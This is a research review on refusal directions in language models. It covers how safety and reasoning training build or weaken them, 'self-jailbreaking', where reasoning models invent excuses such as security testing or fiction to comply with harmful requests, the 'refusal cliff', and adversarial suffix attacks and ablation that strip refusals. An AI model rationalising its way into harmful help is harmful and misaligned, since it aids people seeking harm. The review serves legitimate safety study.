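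Ablation and addition test a direction researchers have already chosen. Patching replaces a whole activation, so it can find where refusal depends on the prompt without assuming which direction matters. Researchers can also patch a single attention head or MLP. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains, putting harmless activations into a harmful run tests which activations are necessary for refusal, and putting harmful activations into a harmless run tests which are sufficient. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the conclusions can change with the metric and the way the prompt is altered.

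In all nine models, patching had its largest effect in late layers. The method may partly explain this. By the last layer, the activation at the final token alone determines the next token, so replacing it should have close to the full effect regardless of how the model was trained.

Patching already had a positive effect at the first layer in every case except Gemma after reasoning SFT. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models learned concepts of harm during pretraining and that post-training left these in place. This is plausible, but patching the fine-tuned models can't show when a representation formed. Early layers also carry a lot of information about the words themselves, so replacing the activations for a harmful request with those for a harmless one could change the answer even if those layers didn't represent harm. Patching the three starting models would be a better test.

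The researchers then looked at individual components in the five layers with the largest effects. In Llama, head 25 in layer 30 worked against refusal under all three methods, with an effect of −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after reasoning SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. Since the head had the same role in three separately trained models, they probably inherited it from the base model, and training reweighted it, changing how much it mattered. After reasoning SFT, an MLP in Llama's layer 31 had a far larger effect than the head, at 0.90.

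In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread refusal fairly evenly across the components tested, with effects of 0.24 to 0.47. Reasoning SFT spread it less evenly, with one MLP promoting refusal and another opposing it. In Qwen, MLPs mattered more than attention heads under every method. Reasoning SFT changed the pattern in every family, but the resulting circuits differed between families.

These measurements are least certain for the reasoning models. Gemma and Qwen wrote a chain of thought before answering, and the researchers had to remove it to tell whether the answer was a refusal. Responses also varied between runs. When the researchers ran the Gemma ORPO model twice under the same conditions, it refused 18 of the 256 harmless prompts the first time but complied with them the second time.

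The layers with the largest patching effects were not the best places to add the refusal direction. In Gemma after reasoning SFT, adding it in layers 22 to 26, where the signal was strong, lowered harmful compliance on a sample of WildJailbreak from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it in the layers identified by patching lowered the rate only from 38.0% to 32.8%. The same was true of Qwen after SFT, but the more effective intervention also cut MMLU accuracy from 59% to 30%. Adding the direction in earlier layers may have reduced compliance more because more of the network then processes the change.

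### The same training on different base models

In their jailbreak study, Chang and colleagues ran the converse experiment, giving 75 different base models the same safety training. The base models came from three pretraining runs on each of 25 sets of data. The team also studied the refusal directions of 12 models trained from three of these base models.

Models trained from the same base model on the same post-training data in different orders had refusal directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.947. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports a cosine similarity of 0.72 between Gemma's SFT and ORPO directions. This larger difference probably reflects more than chance variation in training, although the models that differed only in data order had just 1 billion parameters.

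The refusal directions of models from different pretraining runs had an average cosine of −0.021, about what unrelated directions would have. The models may still have refused in similar ways. Chang and colleagues fitted a rotation from one model's activations to another's and used it to convert the refusal direction. Ablating a model's own direction raised the share of plain harmful requests that it did not refuse from 26% to 94% on average. Ablating an unrotated direction from another pretraining run had almost no effect, but ablating the rotated direction produced 90% of the same rise on average. The rotated direction passed the team's test in 11 of the 12 models. When the rotation was fitted on mismatched prompts, the converted direction produced only 4% of the rise.

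Chang and colleagues conclude from this result only that the direction can transfer by rotation. The result doesn't prove that the rotated direction is the same as the model's own. Some directions that matched closely after rotation worked less well than others that matched only partly. In one of the three base models, the match also depended heavily on the chat template's tokens, which are the same in every prompt.

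The pretraining run also affected which requests the models refused. The correlations given earlier were 0.984 within a run and 0.811 between runs, and changing the pretraining data as well lowered the correlation only slightly further, to 0.779. The result held when the team replaced the safety data. The pretraining data affected how often a model refused more than which requests it refused.

To test whether the refusal direction accounts for these differences, the team adjusted a model's refusal signal along its own refusal direction, matching the signal's strength on each request to that of a model from another pretraining run. Models from different runs agree less on what to refuse than models from the same run, and the edit closed 49% of that gap. When the team assigned the same signal strengths to the wrong requests, agreement fell below its original level. Much of the difference in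 what the models refuse therefore comes from how strongly each request activates the direction.

Chang and colleagues tried the same comparison with a harmfulness direction, but ran into the punctuation problem affecting directions measured at the last token of an instruction. Of their harmful instructions, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs, the final token alone explained at least 97% of the variation along the supposed harmfulness direction, so they decided not to use that direction as a comparison.

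### Rebuilding or reweighting

The three methods produced different refusal directions. If safety training only strengthened a direction that the base model already had, all three should have produced roughly that direction, so unchanged reuse and the simplest form of reweighting both look unlikely. A more complicated form of reweighting remains possible. The refusal direction may be a mixture of several features, as Joad and colleagues suggest, and each method could strengthen a different combination of features from the base model.

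Measurements on Olmo 3 7B suggest that chat training rebuilds the refusal direction rather than reusing the base model's. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of only 0.155 between the base and chat models' refusal directions, about twice the level expected by chance for comparable directions. Ablating one would leave about 98% of a signal along the other. Both directions were very stable across random halves of the prompts, so noise doesn't explain the low cosine. The base model's direction also grew no closer to the chat model's late in pretraining. By comparison, the model's representations of moral content before and after SFT had a cosine of 0.757, and the representation hardly changed during preference training and reinforcement learning.

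Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the base model has only a weak precursor of the refusal direction and that post-training builds almost all of it. But the base model's direction may mostly represent harm rather than refusal, as it may in Llama 3.1, where the base direction barely steers the chat model.

The pretraining comparison also shows that the base model strongly influences the new direction, since repeating the same training on one base model gives nearly the same direction. The base model may already have contained a refusal mechanism, but the result doesn't require one. Under Labunets's first-token account, the direction comes from the output vector of a refusal's first token, which a base model has even if it has never refused anything.

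The evidence fits a new refusal direction built from inherited parts better than it fits an old direction made stronger. Ablating the starting model's direction in the trained models would test this more directly. Nguyen and colleagues added and subtracted directions, but didn't run this test or swap directions between training methods. If ablating the SFT direction stopped a model trained with reasoning SFT from refusing, the two methods would share more of their mechanism than the cosine similarities suggest.

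All nine models learned from fixed examples. Nguyen and colleagues left out reinforcement learning on the model's own responses because the training data would then have differed between methods. They also did not combine reasoning chains with preference training. Hu and colleagues trained such models, but measured their behaviour rather than their refusal directions.

Reinforcement learning could have a different effect because it doesn't prescribe the words of a refusal. In *InvThink* (2025), for example, a model first learns by SFT to reason about how a response could cause harm. It then generates its own responses and gets a higher reward for those that a moderation tool scores as less risky. Both refusals and harmless partial answers can get a high reward, and the reasoning isn't prescribed either. Training of this kind could reuse the direction that SFT created or make it unnecessary.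 OLMo 2's direction persisted through reinforcement learning, but the rewards were for maths and instruction following rather than safety.

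## Qwen2.5 after reasoning training: harm still recognised, compliance raised

All the training methods in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* used examples of refusal. Training data for maths, science or code usually contains none, and training on it can leave a chat model answering most of the harmful requests it used to refuse. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, measured harmful compliance in nine open reasoning models. They looked for the cause of this compliance in one of them, s1.1-7B, using directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model it was trained from.

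### Harmful compliance after reasoning training

Yong and Bach gave each model the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and fixed the length of its chain of thought at 500 tokens. GPT-5 scored the final answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help), and any score above 1 counted as harmful compliance. The reasoning models complied with 60% to 95% of the requests, compared with under 5% for the non-reasoning models.

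These rates are high partly because the scoring is strict. A mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail gets a 2, which counts as compliance. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark with Llama Guard 3 as the judge and reported harmful compliance of 49% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student of DeepSeek's R1 and 37% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama student. Yong and Bach also tested both students, and every reasoning model in their set had a compliance rate of at least 60%.

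The reasoning models could still identify the requests as harmful. When Yong and Bach added a question asking whether each request was safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" for 95% to 99% of them. But the test included no safe requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

The chains of thought suggest how a model can recognise harm and still comply. Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B wrote that the request was a problem, then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and went on to help. The prompt did not mention security testing. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model produces the kind of excuse a user would otherwise have to supply. Other excuses were that the request was hypothetical, fictional or educational, that some good might come of it, or that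 it might be legal somewhere.

GPT-5 also searched the chains for such sentences. On 250 chains that the researchers labelled by hand, it detected self-jailbreaking with 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall. These sentences appeared in 20% to 60% of cases of harmful compliance, depending on the model, so a large share must have some other cause. In over 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the chain also stated that the request was harmful or illegal. The definition given to GPT-5 partly explains that figure, because it described self-jailbreaking as rationalising a request that the model clearly understands to be harmful.

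The s1.1 models did not copy these excuses from their training examples. According to *s1* (2025), the training set has 1,000 problems, with reasoning written by R1. Yong and Bach searched it for typical phrases such as "maybe the user", "fiction" and "hypothetical", and found none.

The researchers also appended s1.1-7B's self-jailbreaking sentences to harmful requests and gave them to models without reasoning training. These excuses got past the refusals of the original Qwen chat model and of chat models from other families. The Qwen model therefore had this weakness before reasoning training. The training may have exposed it by making the model write at length before it answers, which gives it the chance to produce an excuse.

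### Which models had refusals to lose

Of the nine models, the three s1.1 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) are the clearest cases of chat models that refused before reasoning training. All three were trained from Qwen2.5 chat models by SFT. The two R1 students started from base models, so they never had a chat model's refusals.

Yong and Bach also describe two of the models as trained only by reinforcement learning, but neither came directly from a chat model. According to Yong and Bach's appendix, Nvidia's Nemotron model started from an R1 student, and it may have inherited that student's compliance. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) introduced the other model, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, and describes applying reinforcement learning directly to the Qwen3 14B base model. These two models show that self-jailbreaking can occur after reinforcement learning,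 but not that reinforcement learning removes a chat model's refusals.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied that question more directly and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested models trained by RLVR on maths or code, including some that started from Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They report that RLVR improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety on five sets of harmful prompts. They compared these models with two others, including s1.1-32B, that started from the 32-billion-parameter chat model and learned reasoning by SFT.

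They also give a theoretical reason. RLVR usually penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. If p(r) is the starting model's probability of following a path r on some prompt, the best possible trained model follows it with probability

p*(r) = p(r) × exp(g(r)/β) / Z

Here g(r) is the chance that the path earns the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. On a harmful request, a program that checks maths answers should give every path the same reward. The exponential is then the same for refusing and complying, so it cancels. A model that refused 95% of the time before training would therefore still refuse 95% of the time.

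This argument treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves its maths can also change its refusals. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula. They agree with the Olmo 3 results, where reinforcement learning on maths left harmful compliance close to the base model's. For models that start out refusing, imitating reasoning traces seems more likely than RLVR to have caused the drop in refusals.

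### Two directions from the chat model

To study s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach extracted two directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This model had already learned to follow instructions and refuse, though they call it the base model. They chose it over s1.1-7B because their method depends on system prompts, and it responds to them better.

For the compliance direction, they took 100 questions from XSTest and wrote five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model always to help and the other told it always to refuse. They discarded replies that ignored the system prompt, averaged the activations over all the tokens of each remaining reply, and subtracted at every layer:

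compliance direction = mean(replies that help) − mean(replies that refuse)

For the perceived-harmfulness direction, the model had to classify the questions instead of answering them. The system prompts told it to treat every request either as harmful or as benign:

perceived-harmfulness direction = mean("unsafe" verdicts) − mean("safe" verdicts)

Unlike subtracting harmless prompts from harmful ones, this method can use the same questions on both sides of the comparison, so differences in topic and vocabulary largely cancel. But the model gives its verdicts on instruction, so the second direction may partly represent the act of saying "unsafe" rather than the model's own judgment of a request.

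The compliance and perceived-harmfulness directions had an average cosine of about 0.1 and different effects, much like the refusal and harmfulness directions that Zhao and colleagues found. Yong and Bach asked the model to classify whether a request could cause harm. The model refused to do the task when they subtracted the compliance direction, but classified the harmful request as safe when they subtracted the perceived-harmfulness direction.

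The compliance direction should be roughly the reverse of a refusal direction, since subtracting it causes refusals. Yong and Bach did not measure the cosine between the compliance direction and a refusal direction extracted in the usual way, so it is unclear how close to opposite the two are.

### Compliance before the chain of thought

To read s1.1-7B with these directions, the researchers projected its activations onto them at each layer:

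score at layer l = (activation at l · direction at l) / length of all the layers' directions joined into one vector

The divisor is the same for every layer, so layers with longer direction vectors count for more. The scores have no natural unit and are only useful for comparisons.

They first measured compliance at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On the StrongREJECT requests, the chat model's score was strongly negative and s1.1-7B's was strongly positive, with the scores diverging in the later layers. By this measure, reasoning training had made the model more compliant even before it wrote any justification for complying.

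The format of the reply could explain some of this shift in the compliance score. The activation at this token determines the first word of the reply, and a reasoning model opens with its chain of thought whether or not it later refuses. Yang and colleagues found that the R1 students nearly always began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refused. They also compared the students with chat models of the same families, using refusal vectors from the chat models. The students' refusal signal dropped sharply at the first generated token on harmful requests, and in the Llama student it also dropped noticeably on harmless ones.

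Format is unlikely to explain everything. Yong and Bach trained a version of s1.1-7B with some safety examples, described below. It also writes a chain of thought before refusing, but it had a lower compliance score at the same position. The opening words also affect compliance. When Yang and colleagues forced the reply to start with "Safety", harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 37% to 4% in the Llama student and from 49% to 20% in the Qwen student.

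Perceived harmfulness at the end of the prompt is harder to interpret because the result depends on the method used to extract the direction. With a direction averaged over reply tokens, the StrongREJECT requests got negative scores, which would mark them as safe. With a direction computed from prompt tokens, their scores were strongly positive in both models. The second result agrees with the models' stated verdicts, but the projections alone are not enough to establish whether s1.1-7B recognises harm before it starts reasoning.

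### How excuses change the two signals

Both ways of extracting the harmfulness direction gave similar results within the chain of thought. In one example, s1.1-7B received a request for help creating an extremist website. Its chain of thought began by stating that promoting hate is illegal in many places, then suggested that the user might just be curious, writing a story or researching extremism, and ended with a plan to give general instructions with warnings. As these excuses accumulated, perceived harmfulness fell and compliance rose.

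To measure the effect of a single sentence, Yong and Bach used 102 cases of self-jailbreaking that they had annotated by hand. They paused the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had it rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classified it as an excuse. Everything before the sentence stayed the same. They then compared how much the original and the replacement changed each score:

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
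|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Regenerated, without an excuse | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

All six kinds of excuse raised compliance and lowered perceived harmfulness. Treating the request as hypothetical raised compliance the most, by 4.4, and assuming the user had good intentions lowered perceived harmfulness the most, by 4.1.

A regenerated sentence in the same place as the excuse had almost no effect, so the content of the excuse matters. This does not establish that the change in either signal causes the harmful answer, because any text that presents a request as innocent would probably lower a measure of harmfulness, whether or not the measured signal affected the answer.

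The researchers tested this by adding the perceived-harmfulness direction back at every layer, starting right after a self-jailbreaking sentence. Without the intervention, about 90% of the answers scored 3, meaning they accurately outlined how to carry out the request. Adding the direction made the model refuse more often, and adding it more strongly increased refusals further. Subtracting the compliance direction also increased refusals. In another version, the researchers set the strength at each layer in proportion to the measured fall in perceived harmfulness, to reverse the effect of the self-jailbreaking sentence. In the extremist website example, the model then refused and cited the legal and ethical consequences.

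This is causal evidence that s1.1-7B can still turn a signal of harm into a refusal, even after it has reasoned its way to complying. The evidence would be stronger with two controls that Yong and Bach do not report: adding a random vector of the same length, and making the original addition on harmless requests. The second would test whether a strong enough push towards "unsafe" makes the model refuse anything.

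### Fifty safety examples

Yong and Bach then retrained the model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding safety examples from STAR-1 to the same 1,000 reasoning problems. STAR-1 contains 1,000 requests with chains of thought that recall a safety policy and explain how it applies. Adding 50 of these examples reduced harmful compliance from 80.2% to 4.9% on StrongREJECT and from 90.7% to 19.7% on WildJailbreak, without lowering scores on maths and science tests.

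About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking, with the model making excuses for complying in its chain of thought but refusing anyway. An excuse alone is therefore not enough to cause compliance. If refusal works like a threshold, reasoning training may have left the model so close to complying that one excuse could push it past the threshold, while the safety examples moved it further away.

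A small set of examples can apparently produce refusals even without a chat model's refusal mechanism to restore. Yang and colleagues tested R1 students that were trained on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples after their reasoning training. In the Llama student, which never had the chat model's safety training, harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 37.3% to 0.3%. This weakens the argument that 50 examples can only have reawakened a refusal mechanism from the chat model, though the R1 students were trained on 20 times as many examples.

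STAR-1 training can also make a model refuse safe prompts, an effect Yong and Bach did not measure in their own model. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that the training raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 1.6% to 36.4% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. Mixing fifty examples into the reasoning data may have a smaller effect, but the improvement in safety is hard to judge without knowing how often Yong and Bach's model refuses safe prompts.

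### What persists from the chat model, and what about the base model?

Yong and Bach tested forward transfer by adding the chat model's directions to s1.1-7B, and found that the later model still responds to signals along the earlier model's directions. The results fit reweighting best. The path from harm to refusal seems to have survived, but a harmful request produces less refusal than before, and the model's own excuses weaken the harm signal further.

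As in the earlier comparisons, adding the direction is an easier test to pass than ablating it. Nobody has ablated the chat model's refusal direction in s1.1-7B to test whether the remaining refusals depend on it. s1.1-7B still gave a safe answer to about 60 of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, so there are probably enough refusals left for this test.

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue instead that the safety mechanism is still present but is masked by highly active reasoning mechanisms. They scored each weight in the two R1 students by multiplying its size by the strength of its inputs, then removed the weights that ranked in the top 40% on reasoning data but not in the top 30% on safety data. Harmful compliance fell clearly, while removing 20% of the network at random made little difference.

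The result is suggestive, but this pruning method favours refusal because it deliberately keeps the weights that matter most on safety data. The team built that data from AdvBench, which was also one of their two tests. Whatever the pruning uncovered in these students could have come from the base model or from refusals in the distillation data, but it was not left over from a chat model.

Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that the chat models and the R1 students are also sensitive to the same refusal vectors. They took refusal vectors from the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and used them to steer the R1 students. The Llama student's harmful compliance on JailbreakBench was 45% without steering, 75% when steered against the vectors and 21% when steered along them. For the Qwen student, the rates were 59%, 87% and 27%. As with Du and colleagues' two Llama chat models,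 the shared sensitivity could come from the common base model or from learning to write similar refusals.

Yong and Bach's experiments can't resolve this, because they start from a model that had already learned to refuse. They don't test whether the base version of Qwen2.5 7B has the compliance or harmfulness direction, or whether either would affect its behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained from that base model, and s1.1-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All three are public, and extracting a direction from each and ablating it in the other two would cover every stage from base model to reasoning model.

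### A base-model direction for backtracking

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the Llama model distilled from R1 with its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. It studies another behaviour, backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait".

The student first generated reasoning for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both models on this text. For each model, they computed a direction by taking the average activation 8 to 13 tokens before the student backtracked and subtracting the average over the whole text. Using these earlier tokens made the direction more likely to reflect something that leads to backtracking, rather than the word "Wait" itself.

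The two directions had a cosine of about 0.74 at layer 10, where they worked best. Adding the base model's direction to the student made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as much as adding its own direction did. Adding either direction to the base model never produced backtracking. The team concluded that reasoning training had repurposed a representation already in the base model by connecting it to a new behaviour.

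Several controls support this. Vectors from other reasoning steps, such as deduction, had much less effect, and the base model's direction did not directly raise the probability of "wait" as the next word. However, random noise also made the student backtrack somewhat more. The direction was active throughout the student's text, even where no backtracking followed, so it can be only part of the mechanism. Ward and colleagues have not established what the direction represents, and tests of whether it tracks uncertainty were inconclusive. They present the result as an existence proof from one model.

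Refusal in Gemma 2 showed the reverse pattern, with the direction transferring from the chat model to the base model but hardly at all the other way. This may be partly due to method. Ward and colleagues gave both models the same text, written by the model that already backtracked, whereas the refusal studies let each model respond to prompts in its own template. Researchers could apply the backtracking method to refusal by running a base model on a later model's refusals and extracting the direction from that text.

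Ward and colleagues only tested adding the base model's direction, though, not ablating it. Its cosine with the student's own direction is 0.74, so ablating it would leave 45% of a signal along the student's direction, and the student might still backtrack.

Reuse may also depend on the kind of training. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine pairs of base and reasoning models and tried to reproduce the reasoning by activating suitable directions in the base model at the right moments. This recovered about 76% of the performance gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models distilled by SFT. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use existing mechanisms, while distillation adds new ones. If that applies to refusal, s1.1-7B and the R1 students should reuse less of what the base model had.

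### Old refusal directions after domain fine-tuning

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested reusing an old refusal direction in chat models that other developers had fine-tuned on medical, legal or financial text. They used three versions of Llama 2 7B and two of Gemma 2 9B. None of these is a reasoning model, but all started from a chat model that refused.

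The search method of Arditi and colleagues selected the best refusal direction from layer 14 in the Llama chat model. After fine-tuning, it selected a direction from layer 13 in the medical version and layer 12 in the other two. In Gemma, the best layer moved from 31 to 21 after medical training but stayed at 31 after financial training. The best token position changed in four of the five fine-tuned models. Some of these shifts may be small, because the search keeps only the best candidate and several others may be nearly as good.

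Chhabra and colleagues then edited the weights of one layer to strengthen refusal. If h is what a component of that layer writes to the residual stream and r is the refusal direction, the simplest version of the edit changes it to

h′ = h + α(r·h)r

This multiplies whatever the component already writes along r by 1 + α. Unlike ordinary addition, it has no effect if the model no longer produces a signal along the old direction, so a successful edit would be better evidence that the old signal persists.

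The two directions and the two layers were compared in the medical version of Llama, using adversarial suffixes as the attack. Against the unedited model, the attack succeeded on 31% of harmful requests.

| Refusal direction | Attack success with the edit at layer 14 (best before fine-tuning) | At layer 13 (best after fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|
| From the chat model | 20% | 4% |
| From the fine-tuned model | 27% | 25% |

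The old direction worked best at the new layer, perhaps for two reasons. First, the signal along the old direction at that layer was about a quarter weaker after fine-tuning, and the edit compensated for this loss. Almost none of the loss came from changes to the layer's own weights; earlier layers were supplying a weaker input. Second, the old direction distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones better than the new direction did at the last token, from which the model generates the start of its reply.

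The size of the effect is surprising, because an edit of about 1% in a single layer (α was 0.015 for attention and 0.01 for the MLP) seems too small to stop most attacks. Some of the gap between 31% and 4% may be noise, since the search for adversarial suffixes involves chance and the comparison includes no random direction. This version of Llama had never lost its ordinary refusals, since it complied with none of the plain harmful requests even before the edit.

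The financial version of Gemma is a better test, because it complied with 21% of plain harmful requests. A refined edit, which acts mainly on activations typical of harmful prompts, reduced that compliance to zero and raised refusals of harmless prompts by only 1.3 percentage points. The old direction could therefore restore refusals that fine-tuning had removed, at least in this model.

The shifts in layer show that testing an old direction only at its original layer could understate its effect. Yong and Bach avoided this problem by steering s1.1-7B at every layer, but this also means their results can't show whether refusal had moved to a different layer.

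## Refusal signals that hold during thinking and drop before the answer

In s1.1-7B, the harm signal weakened gradually as the model wrote excuses in its chain of thought. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) describes a more abrupt failure in other reasoning models. By their measure, these models appear likely to refuse a harmful request for almost the whole chain of thought, but that likelihood drops in the last few tokens before the answer. They call this drop the refusal cliff and conclude that the models can still refuse but something suppresses the refusal.

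### The refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a single activation whether a model will refuse. The probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, which they call the refusal score:

refusal score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An input of 0 to σ gives a score of 0.5, and an input of 2 gives 0.88.

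They trained the probe on 256 examples. The refusals were harmful AdvBench requests that the model had refused, and the non-refusals were harmless requests from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. For each example, they ran the model on the request, its chain of thought and the fixed tokens that close the thinking, and took the last-layer activation at the final token. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly and also worked well on JailbreakBench.

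They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking. Because chains of thought differ in length, they put all positions on a scale from 0 to 100. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the score on harmful prompts rose gradually, levelled off, and fell sharply at the closing tokens.

Yin and colleagues studied this pattern most closely in two models distilled from R1, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Before the drop, the refusal score was about as high as in safer models from the same families, which they take as a sign that the distilled models recognise harmful requests. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on the safety tests, had little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

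Reinforcement learning may not explain this difference, because sources disagree on how one of the two safer models was trained. Yin and colleagues list both as trained by RLVR, but Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, describe Phi-4-Reasoning as trained by SFT only, with RLVR added in a later version called Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus.

Yin and colleagues also cut the chain of thought short and inserted the closing tokens to make the model answer at once. With less thinking, the refusal signal in the two models distilled from R1 dropped less before the answer, and the models refused more often. Thinking therefore seems to contribute to the failure in these models.

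Thinking doesn't affect refusal the same way in every reasoning model. Ri and colleagues compared four models with thinking turned on and off, and found that the usual outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, thinking tended to make Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B less compliant with both.

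### Harm, refusal and the probe's training data

In the probe's training data, every refusal was a reply to a harmful request and every non-refusal was a reply to a harmless one. The probe could therefore have learned to detect harm rather than refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent the two separately. The data included no harmful requests that the model answered, which is the case the refusal cliff is meant to explain.

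The cliff is some evidence that the probe doesn't only detect harm, though the plateau is harder to interpret. If the probe only detected harm, and the model still recognised the request as harmful, the score should have stayed high at the closing tokens. A good refusal detector should give a low score just before a harmful answer.

Suppose harm adds 2 to the probe's total, and being about to give a helpful answer subtracts 3. Midway through thinking about a harmful request, the model isn't about to answer, so the total is 2 and the score is 0.88. Just before a helpful answer, the total is −1 and the score is 0.27. The score would then drop sharply even though the model was never going to refuse.

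The probe should be most reliable at the last of the closing tokens, even though these tokens are formulaic, because Yin and colleagues trained it there. They did not train it on tokens in the middle of a chain of thought, where the plateau occurs. The probe may also have had very little training overall. If the reported settings are accurate, with 256 examples in batches of 256 and five passes through the data, its weights changed only about five times and may still partly reflect their random starting values.

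The choice of layer also makes the score from Yin and colleagues' probe harder to interpret before the final closing token. The probe reads the last layer, which Arditi and colleagues excluded from their search to avoid directions that only control the next word. At the final closing token, the next word is the first word of the answer, so a signal for "I" or "Sorry" is a good sign of refusal. During the thinking, the next word is part of the reasoning, so the score may depend on how the model phrases its concerns. At the earlier closing tokens, the model is only predicting the rest of a fixed sequence, so a fall in the score there is weak evidence about the answer.

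Ri and colleagues made a comparison that separates refusal from harm better. They sorted replies to harmful prompts by whether the model finally refused, did the same for harmless prompts, and measured how different the last-layer activations of the two groups were at each point in the thinking:

separation = (distance between the group averages)² / variation within the groups

In all nine models they tested, including R1's Llama student, the separation between activations for future refusals and future compliance was high at the first thinking token, fell in the middle and rose again at the end. Yin and colleagues found their plateau in the middle, where the separation was lowest, which suggests that the plateau mostly reflects harm.

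Part of the dip in separation may come from the method, however. The first and last tokens are nearly the same in every chain, but the words a model writes halfway through its thinking vary a lot, which increases the variation within each group.

Readings from single tokens are also noisy. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict harmful answers from the activations of seven reasoning models, again including R1's Llama student. When the probes read one token at a time, their output changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Their AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random safe one, averaged 72.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Probes that combined activations from the whole chain of thought averaged 92.5%.

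Noise makes the drop in any one reply less reliable, which matters because Yin and colleagues later use individual drops to select training data. But noise can't explain why the average score falls at the same place in many replies.

### Comparisons that could rule out other explanations

Yin and colleagues point out that replies to harmless prompts end their thinking with the same closing tokens but have no cliff. This is weak evidence that the tokens don't cause the cliff, because the refusal score on a harmless prompt is presumably already low and has little room to fall. The experiment that cut the thinking short is more convincing, because the drop became smaller even though the closing tokens stayed the same. Those tokens therefore can't be the only cause of the drop.

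The comparison with safer models has a different weakness. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking refuse harmful requests more often, so a probe that detects refusal at the last token should give them higher final scores, whatever happened during the thinking. A better test would compare the harmful requests a model refuses with those it answers. Qwen3 8B could provide enough of both, since it complied with 11.9% of harmful requests from AdvBench and 85.7% of those from WildJailbreak in Ri and colleagues' tests.

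The way Yin and colleagues labelled refusals may also exaggerate the cliff. They counted a reply as a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" appeared in its first 32 tokens. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 50 hand-labelled replies from the Llama model distilled from R1. The method classified every non-refusal correctly but found only 36% of the refusals. Yin and colleagues' examples of refusal were therefore probably genuine, but their probe may miss refusals that use other words.

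The paper's own results suggest that the probe may miss some refusals. In a later experiment, the final refusal score on JailbreakBench more than doubled, so it must have started below 0.5 in at least one model. Yet the unmodified R1 students gave harmful answers to only about 32% of these requests, so low probe scores must have preceded many safe replies. Some of these replies may have been harmless answers rather than refusals, but others could be refusals that the probe missed.

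### Signals at the start of thinking

Yang and colleagues, in *First Token Matters*, place the loss of refusal at the start of thinking, at the first generated token. They measured how much the gap between the refusal signals of each student and its related chat model widened at that token, as a percentage of the average size of the signals. The increase was 189% for the Llama student, 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and 100% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

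The size of this drop doesn't predict how safe a model is. The smaller Qwen student had a much smaller drop than the Llama student, but it complied with more of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

Yin and colleagues trained their refusal probe at the end of the thinking, while Yang and colleagues took refusal vectors from the attention heads that support refusal in chat models. The two studies describe different drops in some of the same models, possibly because their methods respond to different features of the text. Both drops also occur at tokens nearly the same in every reply.

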